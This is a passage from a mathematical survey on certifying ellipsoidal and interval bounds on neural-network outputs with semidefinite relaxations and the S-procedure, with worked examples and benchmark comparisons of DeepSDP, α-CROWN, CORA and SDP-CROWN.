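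Hashemi and colleagues prove a result about fixed sets. If the allowed inputs are the product of q given ellipsoids and both programmes use the same activation constraints, the best objective value with separate multipliers is at least as good as the best value with the ellipsoid d₁ + … + d_q ≤ q. The two values can be equal, as for w = (1, 1) with hard limits. By the argument with the weights sᵢ, the result extends to every other ellipsoid in that family, but with three or more inputs, the gap in the S-procedure can let a suitably tilted enclosing ellipsoid outside the family do better. The result does not extend to a joint confidence ellipsoid, which does not enclose the product of the separate ones. Separate multipliers are the natural choice when the errors have hard limits. When the errors are random, the claim in the main text of their paper that separate ellipsoids are less conservative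 is sometimes false.

It fails more clearly when only the means and covariances are known. Chebyshev's inequality then gives a joint ellipsoid with α = n/(1−p) for n coordinates in total. Without independence, the usual way to get a joint probability of p from q separate ellipsoids is to allow each a failure probability of (1−p)/q. For inputs with n/q coordinates each, the separate factor is then

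(n/q) / ((1−p)/q) = n/(1−p),

the same number. The joint region d₁ + … + d_q ≤ n/(1−p) lies inside the product of the regions dᵢ ≤ n/(1−p), and its probability guarantee is just as strong. The certified output ellipsoid is never larger either, since any solution with separate multipliers stays valid if we replace them by a single multiplier equal to the largest of them. If the inputs are independent, the separate regions can be slightly smaller. For two single numbers at 95%, the separate half-width is 6.28 and the joint radius is 6.32. For w = (1, 1) the bounds on y are then 12.57 with separate intervals and 8.94 with the joint disc.

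### Using both kinds of region

The programme accepts any number of quadratic inequalities, so an engineer can impose the separate ellipsoids and a joint one together, each with its own multiplier. The allowed inputs are then the intersection of these regions. *On Equivalence and Computational Efficiency of the Major Relaxation Methods* (2018) treats the same problem without a network, which is to find a small ellipsoid around an intersection of ellipsoids. It proves that the S-procedure, with one multiplier per ellipsoid, gives the same result as another standard semidefinite relaxation.

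The drawback is that an intersection has a lower probability than either region. If the disc and the pair of intervals are each enlarged to a probability of 97.5%, their intersection has a probability of at least 95%. The half-width is then 3.84 for w = (1, 1), which is wider than the 95% joint disc gives alone, and 2.50 for w = (1, 0), which is wider than either 95% region gives alone. Computing the exact probability of the intersection would recover some of this loss.

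A simpler approach is to solve both programmes and use the treatment that gives the smaller output ellipsoid. Each treatment on its own gives an ellipsoid with the required probability of containing the true output. The engineer has to choose between them before the readings arrive, for instance by testing both on typical inputs. Choosing the smaller ellipsoid at each time step would make the choice depend on the noise, and the probability could fall below the stated level.

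### Correlated errors

The product p^q assumes independent errors. A sensor whose offset drifts slowly makes similar errors in successive readings, so the probability that all the readings stay in their ellipsoids is no longer p^q. For jointly Gaussian errors it is at least p^q, by the Gaussian correlation inequality, so the guarantee still holds. For other distributions the guaranteed probability is 1 − q(1−p), which is 80% for four readings at 95% each, slightly below the 81.5% for independent errors.

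Correlation between readings matters more for the size of the bound. A matrix Σᵢ can describe correlation between the coordinates of one reading, like the covariance of 0.0112 in the slider example, but no Mᵢ contains a term that links two readings. A joint ellipsoid can use the full covariance matrix of the stacked noise. For two Gaussian errors with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the separate intervals from −2.24 to 2.24 still contain both errors with probability at least 95%.

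| Output | Half-width, separate intervals | Half-width, joint ellipse | Half-width of the exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 4.47 | 4.77 | 3.82 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 4.47 | 1.09 | 0.88 |

The joint ellipse gives a slightly worse bound for the sum. For the difference, its bound is four times narrower, because a shared error cancels out and separate intervals cannot represent that cancellation. A network that predicts the next reading from earlier ones may well depend on such differences, since the change between two readings indicates how fast the system is moving. In the examples of Hashemi and colleagues, the noise is independent from one time step to the next, so their separate ellipsoids lose nothing in this way.

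## Sources of looseness in the bound

Even with the best multipliers, the certified ellipsoid is usually larger than the true output set. There are three possible causes, which need different remedies. Even the best-fitting ellipsoid may fit the output set badly (the shape loss). The activation constraints may allow points off the activation function's graph, so the ellipsoid has to cover outputs that the network never produces (the activation loss). And the constraints may imply a containment that no choice of multipliers can prove (the multiplier gap).

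The bound can loosen at three steps, each of which can add volume. The smallest ellipsoid around the output set is at least as large as the set itself. The smallest ellipsoid around all the outputs the constraints allow is at least as large as that ellipsoid, and the certified ellipsoid is at least as large as both. A ReLU network has no activation loss, which is the loss at the second step, because the three ReLU conditions are exact. Its undecided neurons instead loosen the bound at the third step, through the multiplier gap.

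### One constraint: the S-lemma

With a single constraint there is no multiplier gap. Yakubovich proved this in 1971, and the result is now called the S-lemma. Let q₀ and q₁ be quadratic functions, and let q₁ be strictly positive at some point. If q₀(v) ≤ 0 for every v with q₁(v) ≥ 0, then there is a τ ≥ 0 such that

q₀(v) + τq₁(v) ≤ 0 for every v.

Neither function has to be convex. An example from Princeton lecture notes shows that the strictly positive point is necessary. In it, q₁ = −x² and q₀ = x² − x. Only x = 0 satisfies q₁ ≥ 0, and q₀ is 0 there, so the implication holds. But for every τ, x² − x − τx² is positive when x is negative and close enough to 0. An input ellipsoid always meets the condition, because its constraint function equals 1 at the centre.

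If a network has one input ellipsoid and all its neurons are decided, the programme returns the exact output set, which is an ellipsoid.

Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, give three proofs, one of which also explains what goes wrong with more constraints. When no multipliers exist, there is a group of vectors that satisfies the constraints on average although some of its members violate them, like the pair (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the one-neuron example. With one constraint we can always repair such a group. Let z₁ satisfy the constraint and z₂ violate it, and replace them by

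cos θ · z₁ + sin θ · z₂ and −sin θ · z₁ + cos θ · z₂.

Rotating the pair z₁, z₂ by an angle θ leaves z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ unchanged, so the average of every quadratic form is unchanged too. As θ goes from 0° to 90°, the first vector moves from z₁ to z₂, so at some angle it satisfies the constraint with equality. The second vector then accounts for the rest of the constraint's total, which is nonnegative, so it satisfies the constraint too. Repeating this step gives vectors that all satisfy the constraint, and at least one of them must violate the claim. With two constraints, an angle that works for one may not work for the other.

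Suppose that all the neurons are decided and that we shift the coordinates so that every input ellipsoid is centred at 0. The smallest output ellipsoid is then also centred at 0, and none of the quadratic functions has a linear term. For two such constraints in at least three variables, the S-procedure is again exact under mild conditions, according to *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces* (2021). To see why, let X be the average of xxᵀ over a group of inputs. If X must satisfy m linear constraints, some optimal X has a rank r with r(r+1)/2 ≤ m. For m = 2 this forces r = 1, so X comes from a single input that satisfies both constraints.

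If all twelve neurons of the slider network were decided, the programme with two input ellipses would therefore find the smallest ellipse around the outputs. The stadium's ellipse of area 8.16 is also the smallest possible. With three inputs, X can have rank 2, and the bound can then be loose.

### Three inputs and a hexagon

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be y = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃, where the f's are unit vectors in the plane at 0°, 60° and 120°. There are no activation functions. Multiplying out gives

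‖y‖² = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₂x₃.

The inputs fill a cube. Its corners (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1) map to 0, and the other six map to the vertices of a regular hexagon, each at distance 2 from the centre. The smallest ellipse containing the hexagon is unique, so a 60° rotation must leave the ellipse unchanged. It is therefore a circle of radius 2.

The S-procedure bounds ‖y‖² by a weighted sum of squares without cross terms. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes explain diagonal multipliers in the same way, as replacing a difficult quadratic function by one that is easy to optimise. Here

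‖y‖² = 1.5(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) − ½(x₁ − x₂ + x₃)²,

so ‖y‖² ≤ 4.5, which certifies a circle of radius √4.5 ≈ 2.12. Reaching it would need |x₁| = |x₂| = |x₃| = 1 and x₁ − x₂ + x₃ = 0 at once. That is impossible, since a sum of three odd numbers is odd.

This certificate has τ₁ = τ₂ = τ₃ = ⅓, and unequal multipliers cannot give a smaller ellipse. Rotating the plane by 60° takes f₁ to f₂, f₂ to f₃ and f₃ to −f₁, and the sign does not matter because x₁ can be positive or negative. So rotating the ellipse of any valid solution and shifting its multipliers by one place gives another valid solution. The average of the three rotated solutions is also valid because the constraints are convex. It has equal multipliers, its ellipse is a circle, and its area is no larger than the original ellipse's because −log det U is convex. Averaging a solution with its mirror image through 0 shows that the centre can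 stay at 0. The best certificate is therefore a circle with equal multipliers, which has radius √4.5.

A direct calculation gives the same result. When the multipliers sum to 1, the certified ellipse has area π√(0.75/(τ₁τ₂τ₃)), which is smallest when the multipliers are equal. For example, (½, ¼, ¼) gives a larger area of 15.39.

| Set | Area | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | 10.39 | |
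| Smallest ellipse, a circle of radius 2 | 12.57 | 21% |
| Certified ellipse, a circle of radius 2.12 | 14.14 | 12.5% |

The shape loss is 21% and the multiplier gap 12.5%. The single-ellipsoid treatment would give the same circle, since it amounts to equal multipliers.

The gap comes from two invalid inputs, (1.41, 0.71, −0.71) and (0, 1.22, 1.22). Each breaks at least one limit, but the average of each xᵢ² over the two is exactly 1, and both outputs have length 2.12. Rotating the pair by 45° brings x₁ within its limit in both vectors, but then one has x₂ = 1.37 and the other x₃ = 1.37. The pair's matrix X has ones on the diagonal and entries of ±½ elsewhere. Pólik and Terlaky use the same matrix, up to scale and the sign of x₂, to show that the S-lemma fails for three constraints. They call an extension to three or more "practically hopeless".

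### Closing the gap

More constraints can remove the false inputs. The products of two limits that Fazlyab and colleagues tried for boxes, such as (1 + x₁)(1 − x₂) ≥ 0, don't work here. If we take the two false inputs together with their negatives, every such product has a positive average. A constraint that links all three inputs does work:

x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ ≤ 1.

The left side is linear in each variable separately, so its maximum over the cube is at a corner, where it is either 1 or −3. For the false inputs its average is 1.5. With this constraint and the multiplier ¼ throughout,

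¼(3 − x₁² − x₂² − x₃²) + ¼(1 − x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) + ‖y‖²/4 − 1 = 0,

which certifies the circle of radius 2 exactly. There are four such inequalities for every three inputs, so the eight numbers that enter the tank network would give 224. When the inputs are vectors, the same inequalities hold for their components along chosen directions, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

Another remedy is to bound the output in one direction at a time. For a linear network, the claim cᵀy ≤ d is linear and the input constraints are convex. The Farkas theorem, which Pólik and Terlaky use as their starting point, then guarantees that multipliers exist for any number of constraints. The gap appears only because bounding the output by an ellipsoid requires maximising a convex function, ‖Uy + V‖², which is not a convex problem. For the hexagon, three pairs of these directional bounds, each pair forming a strip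 of half-width √3, give the hexagon exactly.

### How large the gap can be

Probably no method is both fast and exact for any number of inputs. Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2002), in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems*, note that the corresponding problems in robust optimisation are usually NP-hard when the uncertain data lie in a box or an intersection of ellipsoids. They solve a single semidefinite programme as an approximation. For linear networks, the error of such an approximation is bounded.

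When every input is a number in an interval, *Semidefinite relaxation and nonconvex quadratic optimization* (Nesterov, 1997) limits how loose the bound can be. Zhang restates the result for a positive semidefinite objective, showing that the true maximum is at least 2/π times the relaxed one. The proof takes a solution X of the relaxed problem and constructs actual inputs by rounding each entry of a random Gaussian vector with covariance X to 1 or −1, according to its sign. The average of xᵢxⱼ is Xᵢⱼ before rounding and (2/π) arcsin Xᵢⱼ afterwards. The matrix with entries arcsin Xᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ is positive semidefinite, so the average objective after rounding is at least 2/π times the relaxed maximum.

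For the hexagon, arcsin ½ = π/6, so the entries ±½ become ±⅓ and the average of ‖y‖² falls from 4.5 to 4. Since 4 is the true maximum, every rounded input must land on a vertex. Rounding can also test the gap, because if a rounded input produces an output on or near the boundary of the certified ellipsoid, the bound is tight or nearly tight in that direction.

The S-procedure overestimates ‖Uy‖² by a factor of at most π/2, so it can certify the true smallest ellipsoid after enlarging every half-axis by a factor of at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. With two outputs, the certified area is therefore at most 57% larger than the smallest possible. With m outputs, the certified volume is at most (π/2)^(m/2) times the smallest possible. The hexagon's 12.5% is well below the 57% limit.

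*On maximization of quadratic form over intersection of ellipsoids with common center* (Nemirovski, Roos and Terlaky, 1999) proves that, for q general ellipsoids with a common centre, the relaxed maximum is at most 2 ln(2q²) times the true maximum. An elementary argument also limits the looseness. The single ellipsoid d₁ + … + d_q ≤ q, shrunk by a factor of √q, fits inside the set of allowed inputs. By the S-lemma, the programme can then certify the smallest output ellipsoid enlarged by a factor of √q.

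| Input ellipsoids q | Largest half-axis factor, elementary | Largest half-axis factor, Nemirovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| 11 | 3.32 | 3.31 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 4.45 |

The logarithmic limit is better only from eleven ellipsoids on, so it gives no improvement for the four readings of the tank network. Nemirovski and colleagues show that its dependence on q is of the right order in general, but their setting allows any ellipsoids with a common centre and any quadratic form. In a stacked input, each ellipsoid restricts only its own coordinates and the form is positive semidefinite, so the worst case may be milder.

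### Minkowski sums and the same multipliers

When all the neurons are decided, the output set is a Minkowski sum of ellipsoids, so the results above also apply to enclosing such a sum. The S-procedure can certify only the ellipsoids that the multipliers generate for a linear map, and any ellipsoid that contains one of them. The smallest ellipsoid it can certify is the smallest one that encloses the sum when the sum has two terms, but it may not be when the sum has three, as the hexagon shows.

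The intersection of all the ellipsoids in the family is exactly the Minkowski sum, according to lecture slides from syscop (2021), a control-engineering group. Someone who only needs to test whether a point is possible can therefore check it against several of these ellipsoids instead of looking for the best one. When Hashemi and colleagues add an ellipse for the noise in the next reading to their output ellipse, they also advise testing the sum directly, without enclosing it in another ellipse.

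Two papers from 2026 extend the multiplier argument to matrix ellipsoids, which control engineers use when a whole table of measurements is noisy. A matrix ellipsoid consists of the matrices X with

(X − C)ᵀQ⁻¹(X − C) ⪯ R,

so it has two shape matrices, Q and R. For a sum of K terms F_k𝓔_kG_k, with one multiplier α_k per term, the enclosing family is

Q(α) = Σ F_kQ_kF_kᵀ/α_k and R(α) = Σ α_kG_kᵀR_kG_k.

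For ordinary ellipsoids R(α) is just the sum of the α's, and setting it to 1 gives back the earlier family.

*Scalable Outer Approximation of Minkowski Sums of Matrix Ellipsoids for Data-Driven Control* (Kaminaga and Sasahara, 2026) gives a way to choose the multipliers without matrix inequalities. A closed formula gives the multipliers that minimise the sum of the squared half-axes. Let a_k be the trace of F_kQ_kF_kᵀ and b_k the trace of G_kᵀR_kG_k. The sum to minimise is (Σ a_k/α_k)(Σ α_kb_k). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is smallest when α_k is proportional to √(a_k/b_k). For the stadium, the formula gives multipliers of 0.59 and 0.41 and an area of 8.33, which is 2% more than the best.

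Volume is harder to minimize because, for matrices, it is not a convex function of the α's. Kaminaga and Sasahara use an iteration that replaces the logarithm of the determinant by its tangent at each step, so that each update has a closed formula and the volume never grows. They prove only that the iteration converges to stationary points. Their other 2026 paper makes the problem convex by using the logarithms of the α's as variables, so every stationary point is a minimum.

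Neither paper closes the multiplier gap. The gap may matter in Kaminaga and Sasahara's intended application, because one of the noise models gives every measured number its own interval. The sum then has one term for each measured number, so the sum gets longer as the data does.

### When neurons are undecided

The guarantees of Nesterov and of Nemirovski and colleagues require constraints that are ellipsoids around a common centre, or convex conditions on the squared variables. Activation constraints have neither form, because y² = xy is not convex, and y ≥ x and y ≥ 0 are linear in x and y. Nesterov's *Global Quadratic Optimization via Conic Relaxation* (1998) allows an indefinite objective but still requires convex constraints on the squared variables.

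A small network shows that no constant factor can limit the looseness in general. Let x lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes a₁ = max(0, x) and a₂ = max(0, −x), whose sum is |x|, and the second layer outputs b = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1). The output is 0 for every allowed input. Interval arithmetic puts a₁ and a₂ between 0 and 1, so it puts the last neuron's input between −1 and 1, which leaves undecided whether the neuron is active.

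Consider two false points with the correct values of a₁ and a₂. One has x = 0 and b = −0.2, and the other has x = 1 and b = 0.4.

| Expression | x = 0, b = −0.2 | x = 1, b = 0.4 | Average | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | ≥ 0 |
| b − (a₁ + a₂ − 1) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | ≥ 0 |
| b(a₁ + a₂ − 1) − b² | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 | = 0 |
| b(1 − b) | −0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | ≥ 0 |

The repeated-activation constraints hold at both points. No multipliers can exclude the pair, so the average of (Ub + V)² over the two points must be at most 1. The two values of b differ by 0.6, so this average is at least 0.09U². Hence U is at most 10/3, and the length of the certified interval, 2/U, is at least 0.6, although the true output is a single number.

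Better local bounds solve the problem. The one-layer programme proves that a₁ + a₂ never exceeds 1, because

(1 − x²) + 2(xa₁ − a₁²) + 2(−xa₂ − a₂²) + (a₁ + a₂)² − 1 = −(x − a₁ + a₂)².

The last neuron is then always off, and the bound becomes exact. So it can help to run a small programme for the input of each undecided neuron before running the large one.

The constraints that describe tanh also loosen the bound. If y = tanh x and x lies between −1 and 1, then y lies between −0.76 and 0.76. The two standard constraints also allow x = y = 1, and no choice of multipliers can exclude a point that satisfies every constraint. The certified interval is therefore at least [−1, 1], which is 31% longer than the true interval. Tightening it requires a new constraint, and in this example the local bound y² ≤ 0.58 makes the interval exact.

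To find out which loss dominates in a given network, one can bound the output in a single direction and inspect the matrix of averages that the solver returns with the multipliers. A rank-one matrix describes a single point. If that point lies on the graph of the activation functions, it corresponds to a real input and the bound is exact in that direction; otherwise, there is an activation loss. A higher rank suggests a multiplier gap, although it can also arise when two real inputs reach the same extreme. The rank is less informative when the bound is an ellipsoid, because the smallest ellipsoid normally touches the output set at several points.

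Splitting a neuron also tests for looseness, and can reduce it. We impose the matrix inequality twice with the same U and V, once with the neuron on and once with it off, using separate multipliers for each copy. The reduction in the ellipsoid's volume measures how much that neuron contributed to the looseness. Splitting k neurons takes 2ᵏ copies of the inequality, so this is practical only for a few neurons.

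### The shape of the output set

The shape loss is bounded if the output set is convex. By the Löwner–John theorem, shrinking the smallest ellipsoid around a convex set in m dimensions by a factor of m about its centre gives an ellipsoid that fits inside the set. If the set is symmetric about a point, the factor is √m. With two outputs, the half-axes of the smallest ellipse are at most twice as long as those of an ellipse inside the set, and a triangle reaches this limit. For the hexagon, the ratio is 2/√3 ≈ 1.15.

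Output sets of ReLU networks, such as the wedge with two spikes, are often not convex. An ellipsoid that contains two outputs also contains the line segment between them, so it has to cover the space between the spikes, and its volume can be arbitrarily many times that of the true set.

Sampling separates the shape loss from the losses due to the constraints and multipliers. The smallest ellipsoid around many sampled outputs is never larger than the smallest one around the full output set. If the certified ellipsoid is only slightly larger than the sampled one, better constraints or multipliers can shrink it very little, and the remaining excess is due to the shape. If it is much larger, either the constraints and multipliers cause the excess or the samples have missed part of the set.

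When the output set is far from ellipsoidal, a different description of it helps more than a better ellipsoid. Every certified set contains all the outputs, so their intersection does too, and one can intersect the smallest ellipsoid with bounds in a few directions. If the certified sets are convex, their intersection is also convex and still includes the space between any two spikes of the output set. Removing that space requires dividing the input set into parts, computing an ellipsoid for each and using their union, which requires solving one optimisation programme per part.

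## Measured tightness and running time

Measuring how much these losses matter on actual networks takes experiments, but few published ones use ellipsoids for both inputs and outputs. Most bound the outputs by intervals or polytopes.

### The 2019 experiments

In their ellipsoid paper, Fazlyab and colleagues tested networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 ReLU neurons, all with random weights. The input was Gaussian with mean (1, 1) and variances 1 and 2, so the 95% input ellipse has half-axes of 2.45 and 3.46. They present the results as plots of the certified ellipse around 10,000 sampled outputs and around the image of the input ellipse. The paper doesn't report area ratios or running times.

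In the companion paper on safety verification, Fazlyab and colleagues bounded the largest value of one output for random ReLU networks with ten inputs, each between 0.8 and 1.2, and averaged the results over 100 networks at each depth. They compared the bound from their programme, DeepSDP, with the exact maximum from integer programming and with bounds from an earlier semidefinite relaxation and from linear programming.

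| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Earlier semidefinite bound | Linear programming bound | DeepSDP time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 8.3 |
| 3 | not computed | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | 34 |
| 4 | not computed | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | 79 |
| 5 | not computed | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 | 165 |

DeepSDP's bound was 5% above the exact maximum with one hidden layer and 24% above it with two. There are no exact values for deeper networks, so we can't tell how loose the bound was there. The percentages also change if a constant is added to the output, so they can't be compared with the interval widths in later studies. The table is now mostly of historical interest because it predates the fast linear methods that compete with semidefinite programmes today.

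Fazlyab and colleagues also tested the repeated-activation constraints. They saw no loss of tightness when they dropped the constraints between neurons in the same layer, but the constraints between layers tightened the bounds considerably in deep networks. The constraints for most pairs of neurons appeared to be redundant, though they could not tell in advance which ones.

### Tanh networks with box inputs

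Khalife and colleagues ran a larger benchmark in 2026 on tanh networks with random weights and two outputs. They varied the number of inputs (10, 20 or 40), hidden layers (2, 4 or 6) and neurons per layer (16, 32 or 64), and averaged the results over 100 networks for each of the 27 combinations. Every input lay between −1 and 1, and the task was to bound each output by an interval.

They solved the semidefinite programme once with their nine verified constraints per neuron (the fitted constraints) and once with only the two standard ones (the generic constraints). They also ran three tools that don't use semidefinite programming. CORA encloses each layer's values in a zonotope, the image of a box under an affine map. NNV uses star sets, which are affine images of polytopes. α-CROWN bounds each activation function above and below by straight lines, combines these into linear bounds on the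 whole network, and adjusts the lines' slopes by gradient steps.

The percentages below show how much wider each method's intervals were than those from the fitted constraints. A negative number means narrower.

| Inputs | Layers | Width | Generic constraints | α-CROWN | CORA | Time, fitted (s) | Time, generic (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16 | +72.4 | −1.5 | +15.8 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
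| 10 | 6 | 16 | +94.7 | −24.5 | +10.7 | 3.66 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 2 | 64 | +87.7 | +2.0 | +25.1 | 10.8 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 6 | 64 | +87.7 | +10.1 | +22.4 | 300.8 | 14.6 |
| 40 | 2 | 16 | +38.7 | +2.6 | +15.7 | 1.65 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | +93.3 | −13.8 | +10.0 | 6.29 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 2 | 64 | +73.0 | +18.7 | +22.7 | 17.7 | 2.55 |
| 40 | 6 | 64 | +84.4 | +24.8 | +29.1 | 378.0 | 17.6 |

Across all 27 combinations, the generic constraints gave intervals 38.7% to 94.8% wider than the fitted constraints. NNV's intervals were 35.5% to 103.8% wider, and CORA's were 10.0% to 36.4% wider. CORA therefore gave narrower intervals than the generic semidefinite programme in every combination, and it took at most 0.13 seconds. The 2019 framework can do better than this generic version, which left out the repeated-activation constraints and the narrower sectors that local bounds allow.

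α-CROWN did best on narrow, deep networks. At width 16 its intervals were 7.9% narrower than the fitted programme's on average. At width 64 they were wider for every depth and number of inputs, by up to 26.6%. But Khalife and colleagues gave α-CROWN only 20 gradient steps, while the experiments in *SDP-CROWN* gave it 300, so part of its disadvantage may come from stopping early. The times are not directly comparable either, because α-CROWN ran on a GPU and the other methods on a desktop processor.

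This benchmark is only indirect evidence about ellipsoids, because the inputs were boxes and the outputs intervals. The input side is close to the ellipsoidal problem, since a box is a product of one-dimensional ellipsoids with one multiplier each. The output side is less comparable, because an interval fits a single output without any shape loss, and only linear claims need proving, which avoids part of the multiplier gap. As a rough guide to scale, an ellipse whose half-axes both grew by 38.7% would have 1.9 times the area, and one whose half-axes both grew by 94.8% would have 3.8 times.

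The only ellipsoids in the paper are for a car suspension with no neural network, whose control force saturates at 100 newtons. The aim is to find the smallest ellipsoid that the system's state never leaves. Five constraints for the saturation curve gave an ellipsoid inside the one from the usual sector constraint, and the objective −log det fell from 14.60 to 9.71. If the matrix in that objective is the P in xᵀPx ≤ 1, the volume shrank by a factor of about 11.5.

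The gain was smaller on a trained tanh network, an aircraft controller with 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and four outputs. Averaged over 360 directions, the fitted programme's bounds were 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's and 6.4% tighter than NNV's. The fitted programme took 28.5 seconds for all the directions, or 0.08 seconds each, while α-CROWN took 3.6 seconds in total. Each programme had taken several seconds on random networks with the same number of neurons. Khalife and colleagues don't explain why the controller took less time per direction, but they may have solved many directions in parallel.

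### Trained ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, Khalife and colleagues used ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision avoidance networks that is a standard test for verification tools. The table gives the average interval width for the first of each network's five outputs over the input set of one standard test property.

| Method | Average width | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron ReLU constraints | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
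| The same, with neurons coupled in blocks of up to ten | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| The same, with tighter local bounds from polytopes | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus the polytopes |
| NNV | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |

Five outputs need ten bounds, which take about 83 seconds per network to compute with the single-neuron constraints and about 40 minutes with the coupled blocks. CORA did well on random tanh networks, but here its intervals were 56 times as wide as the best method's, so a ranking of methods on one kind of network may not hold for another.

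Coupling the neurons narrowed the intervals by 30% but took 29 times as long. This seems to conflict with the 2019 finding that coupling pairs of neurons within a layer adds nothing, since blocks of ten neurons mostly stay within a layer. But the blocks allow more kinds of constraint than the repeated-activation family, and the networks were trained instead of random. The experiments don't separate the effects of these two differences.

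The polytopes tightened the local bounds by 39% in the fifth hidden layer and 62% in the sixth, compared with interval arithmetic. Adding directions that compare pairs of neurons raised the reduction in the deepest layer to 96–98%, but required more computation. Khalife and colleagues also passed the tighter local bounds to α-CROWN, which shrank its output intervals by about 33%. A semidefinite programme can therefore be a useful first step before a faster method.

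They went on to verify three standard safety properties on every network to which they apply. Two of these require that at least one of y₂, …, y₅ is no larger than y₁. One programme can handle this by proving that

λ₁(y₂ − y₁) + λ₂(y₃ − y₁) + λ₃(y₄ − y₁) + λ₄(y₅ − y₁) ≤ 0

for nonnegative λ's that are not all zero, because the sum would be positive if all four differences were positive. When no such λ's exist for the whole input set, the method splits the set and tries again on each part.

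### Why the time grows with the number of neurons

The largest tanh networks had 40 inputs and 384 neurons, so the matrix has 425 rows: one for each input, one for each neuron and one for the constant. The fitted constraints use 3,456 multipliers for the neurons, and the generic constraints use 768. By Vandenberghe and Boyd's rule, each iteration of the solver takes about as much work as a least-squares problem with one unknown per multiplier and one equation per matrix entry. Doubling the neurons doubles the unknowns and roughly quadruples the equations, which multiplies the work by about 16.

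The measured running time grew more slowly, at close to the cube of the number of neurons. Going from two layers of 64 neurons to six multiplied the time by 28 with 10 inputs and by 21 with 40 inputs. The solver probably benefits because each constraint touches only a few entries of the matrix. A repeated-activation constraint for every pair of neurons would add 73,536 multipliers for the largest network, and the number of multipliers would then grow with the square of the number of neurons.

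The simplest way to reduce the running time is pruning, which removes the decided neurons before building the matrix. If half the neurons are decided and time grows with the cube of the number of neurons, the programme runs about eight times faster. Pruning doesn't loosen the bound when each constraint involves one neuron, because a decided neuron is exactly linear. It can loosen the bound slightly with repeated-activation constraints. For an always-off neuron i and an undecided neuron j, that constraint reduces to xᵢyⱼ ≤ 0, which is lost when neuron i is removed unless we add it back. Tanh neurons are never exactly linear, so pruning doesn't help with them.

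Sparsity can also shrink the programme. If no constraint links neurons in different layers, the matrix can be nonzero only within a layer, between neighbouring layers, and in the row and column of the constant. This pattern is chordal, which means that if a line joins every two rows whose shared entry can be nonzero, every loop of four or more rows has a line between two rows that are not neighbours in the loop. A matrix with a chordal pattern is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of negative semidefinite matrices, each nonzero only in the rows and columns of one fully connected group. Here each group consists of two neighbouring layers and the constant.

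For the largest tanh network, this replaces a matrix of 425 rows with one of 105 rows and five of 129. The time to factorise a matrix grows with the cube of its size, so this part of the work falls by a factor of about 6.5. But the solver must also decide how to divide the entries that neighbouring groups share, which adds 10,725 unknowns and can cancel the gain if the solver handles them poorly. The decomposition is exact, and the loss of accuracy comes from leaving out the constraints between layers, which would fill the zero blocks and which Fazlyab and colleagues found useful in deep networks.

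### Fast bounds for Euclidean balls

None of these savings makes the method feasible for a large image classifier. A symmetric matrix for 65,000 neurons has more than two billion independent entries, which take about 17 gigabytes to store. Fast linear methods can handle such networks, but they give loose bounds when the input set is a ball because they first enclose the ball in a box. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

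*SDP-CROWN* keeps the linear bounds and improves their constant term. Suppose a layer's neuron inputs x lie in a ball of radius ρ around 0. Given vectors c and g, we want the largest h for which cᵀReLU(x) ≥ gᵀx + h on the whole ball. Write x = u − v, where u is the positive part of x and v the negative part. Then

cᵀReLU(x) − gᵀx = Σᵢ [(cᵢ − gᵢ)uᵢ + gᵢvᵢ].

On the ball, (λ/2)(ρ² − ‖x‖²) is nonnegative for every λ ≥ 0, so subtracting it gives a lower bound. This is the S-procedure again, with one multiplier for the ball. Since uᵢ and vᵢ are never both positive, ‖x‖² is the sum of all the uᵢ² and vᵢ², and the expression splits into a separate small problem for each neuron. Let mᵢ be the smallest of cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ and 0. Neuron i contributes at least −mᵢ²/(2λ), so we can take

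h = −½(λρ² + ‖m‖²/λ).

The best λ is ‖m‖/ρ, which gives h = −ρ‖m‖. The usual box method gives −ρ(|m₁| + … + |mₙ|), which is up to √n times as large in magnitude. There is no longer a semidefinite programme to solve, and each layer adds one number, λ, tuned by gradient steps.

For example, when the function is −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the unit disc and g = (−½, −½), the box gives h = −1 and the new formula gives h = −0.71. Minimising the linear function g·x + h over the disc then gives lower bounds of −1.71 and −1.41 respectively. The true minimum is −1.41.

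In deeper layers the method needs a ball around each layer's neuron inputs, and it computes the radius by multiplying the previous radius by the largest singular value of the weight matrix. The paper gives the centre as the product of the weight matrices applied to the input's centre. This leaves out the activation functions, so the ball can fail to contain the true values. The ball is valid if its centre is the layer's actual value at the input's centre, because a ReLU never increases distances.

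The developers measured verified accuracy on the first 200 test images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), using one GPU. An attack that searches for misclassified images gives an upper limit on the accuracy any method could verify. The neuron counts include inputs and outputs.

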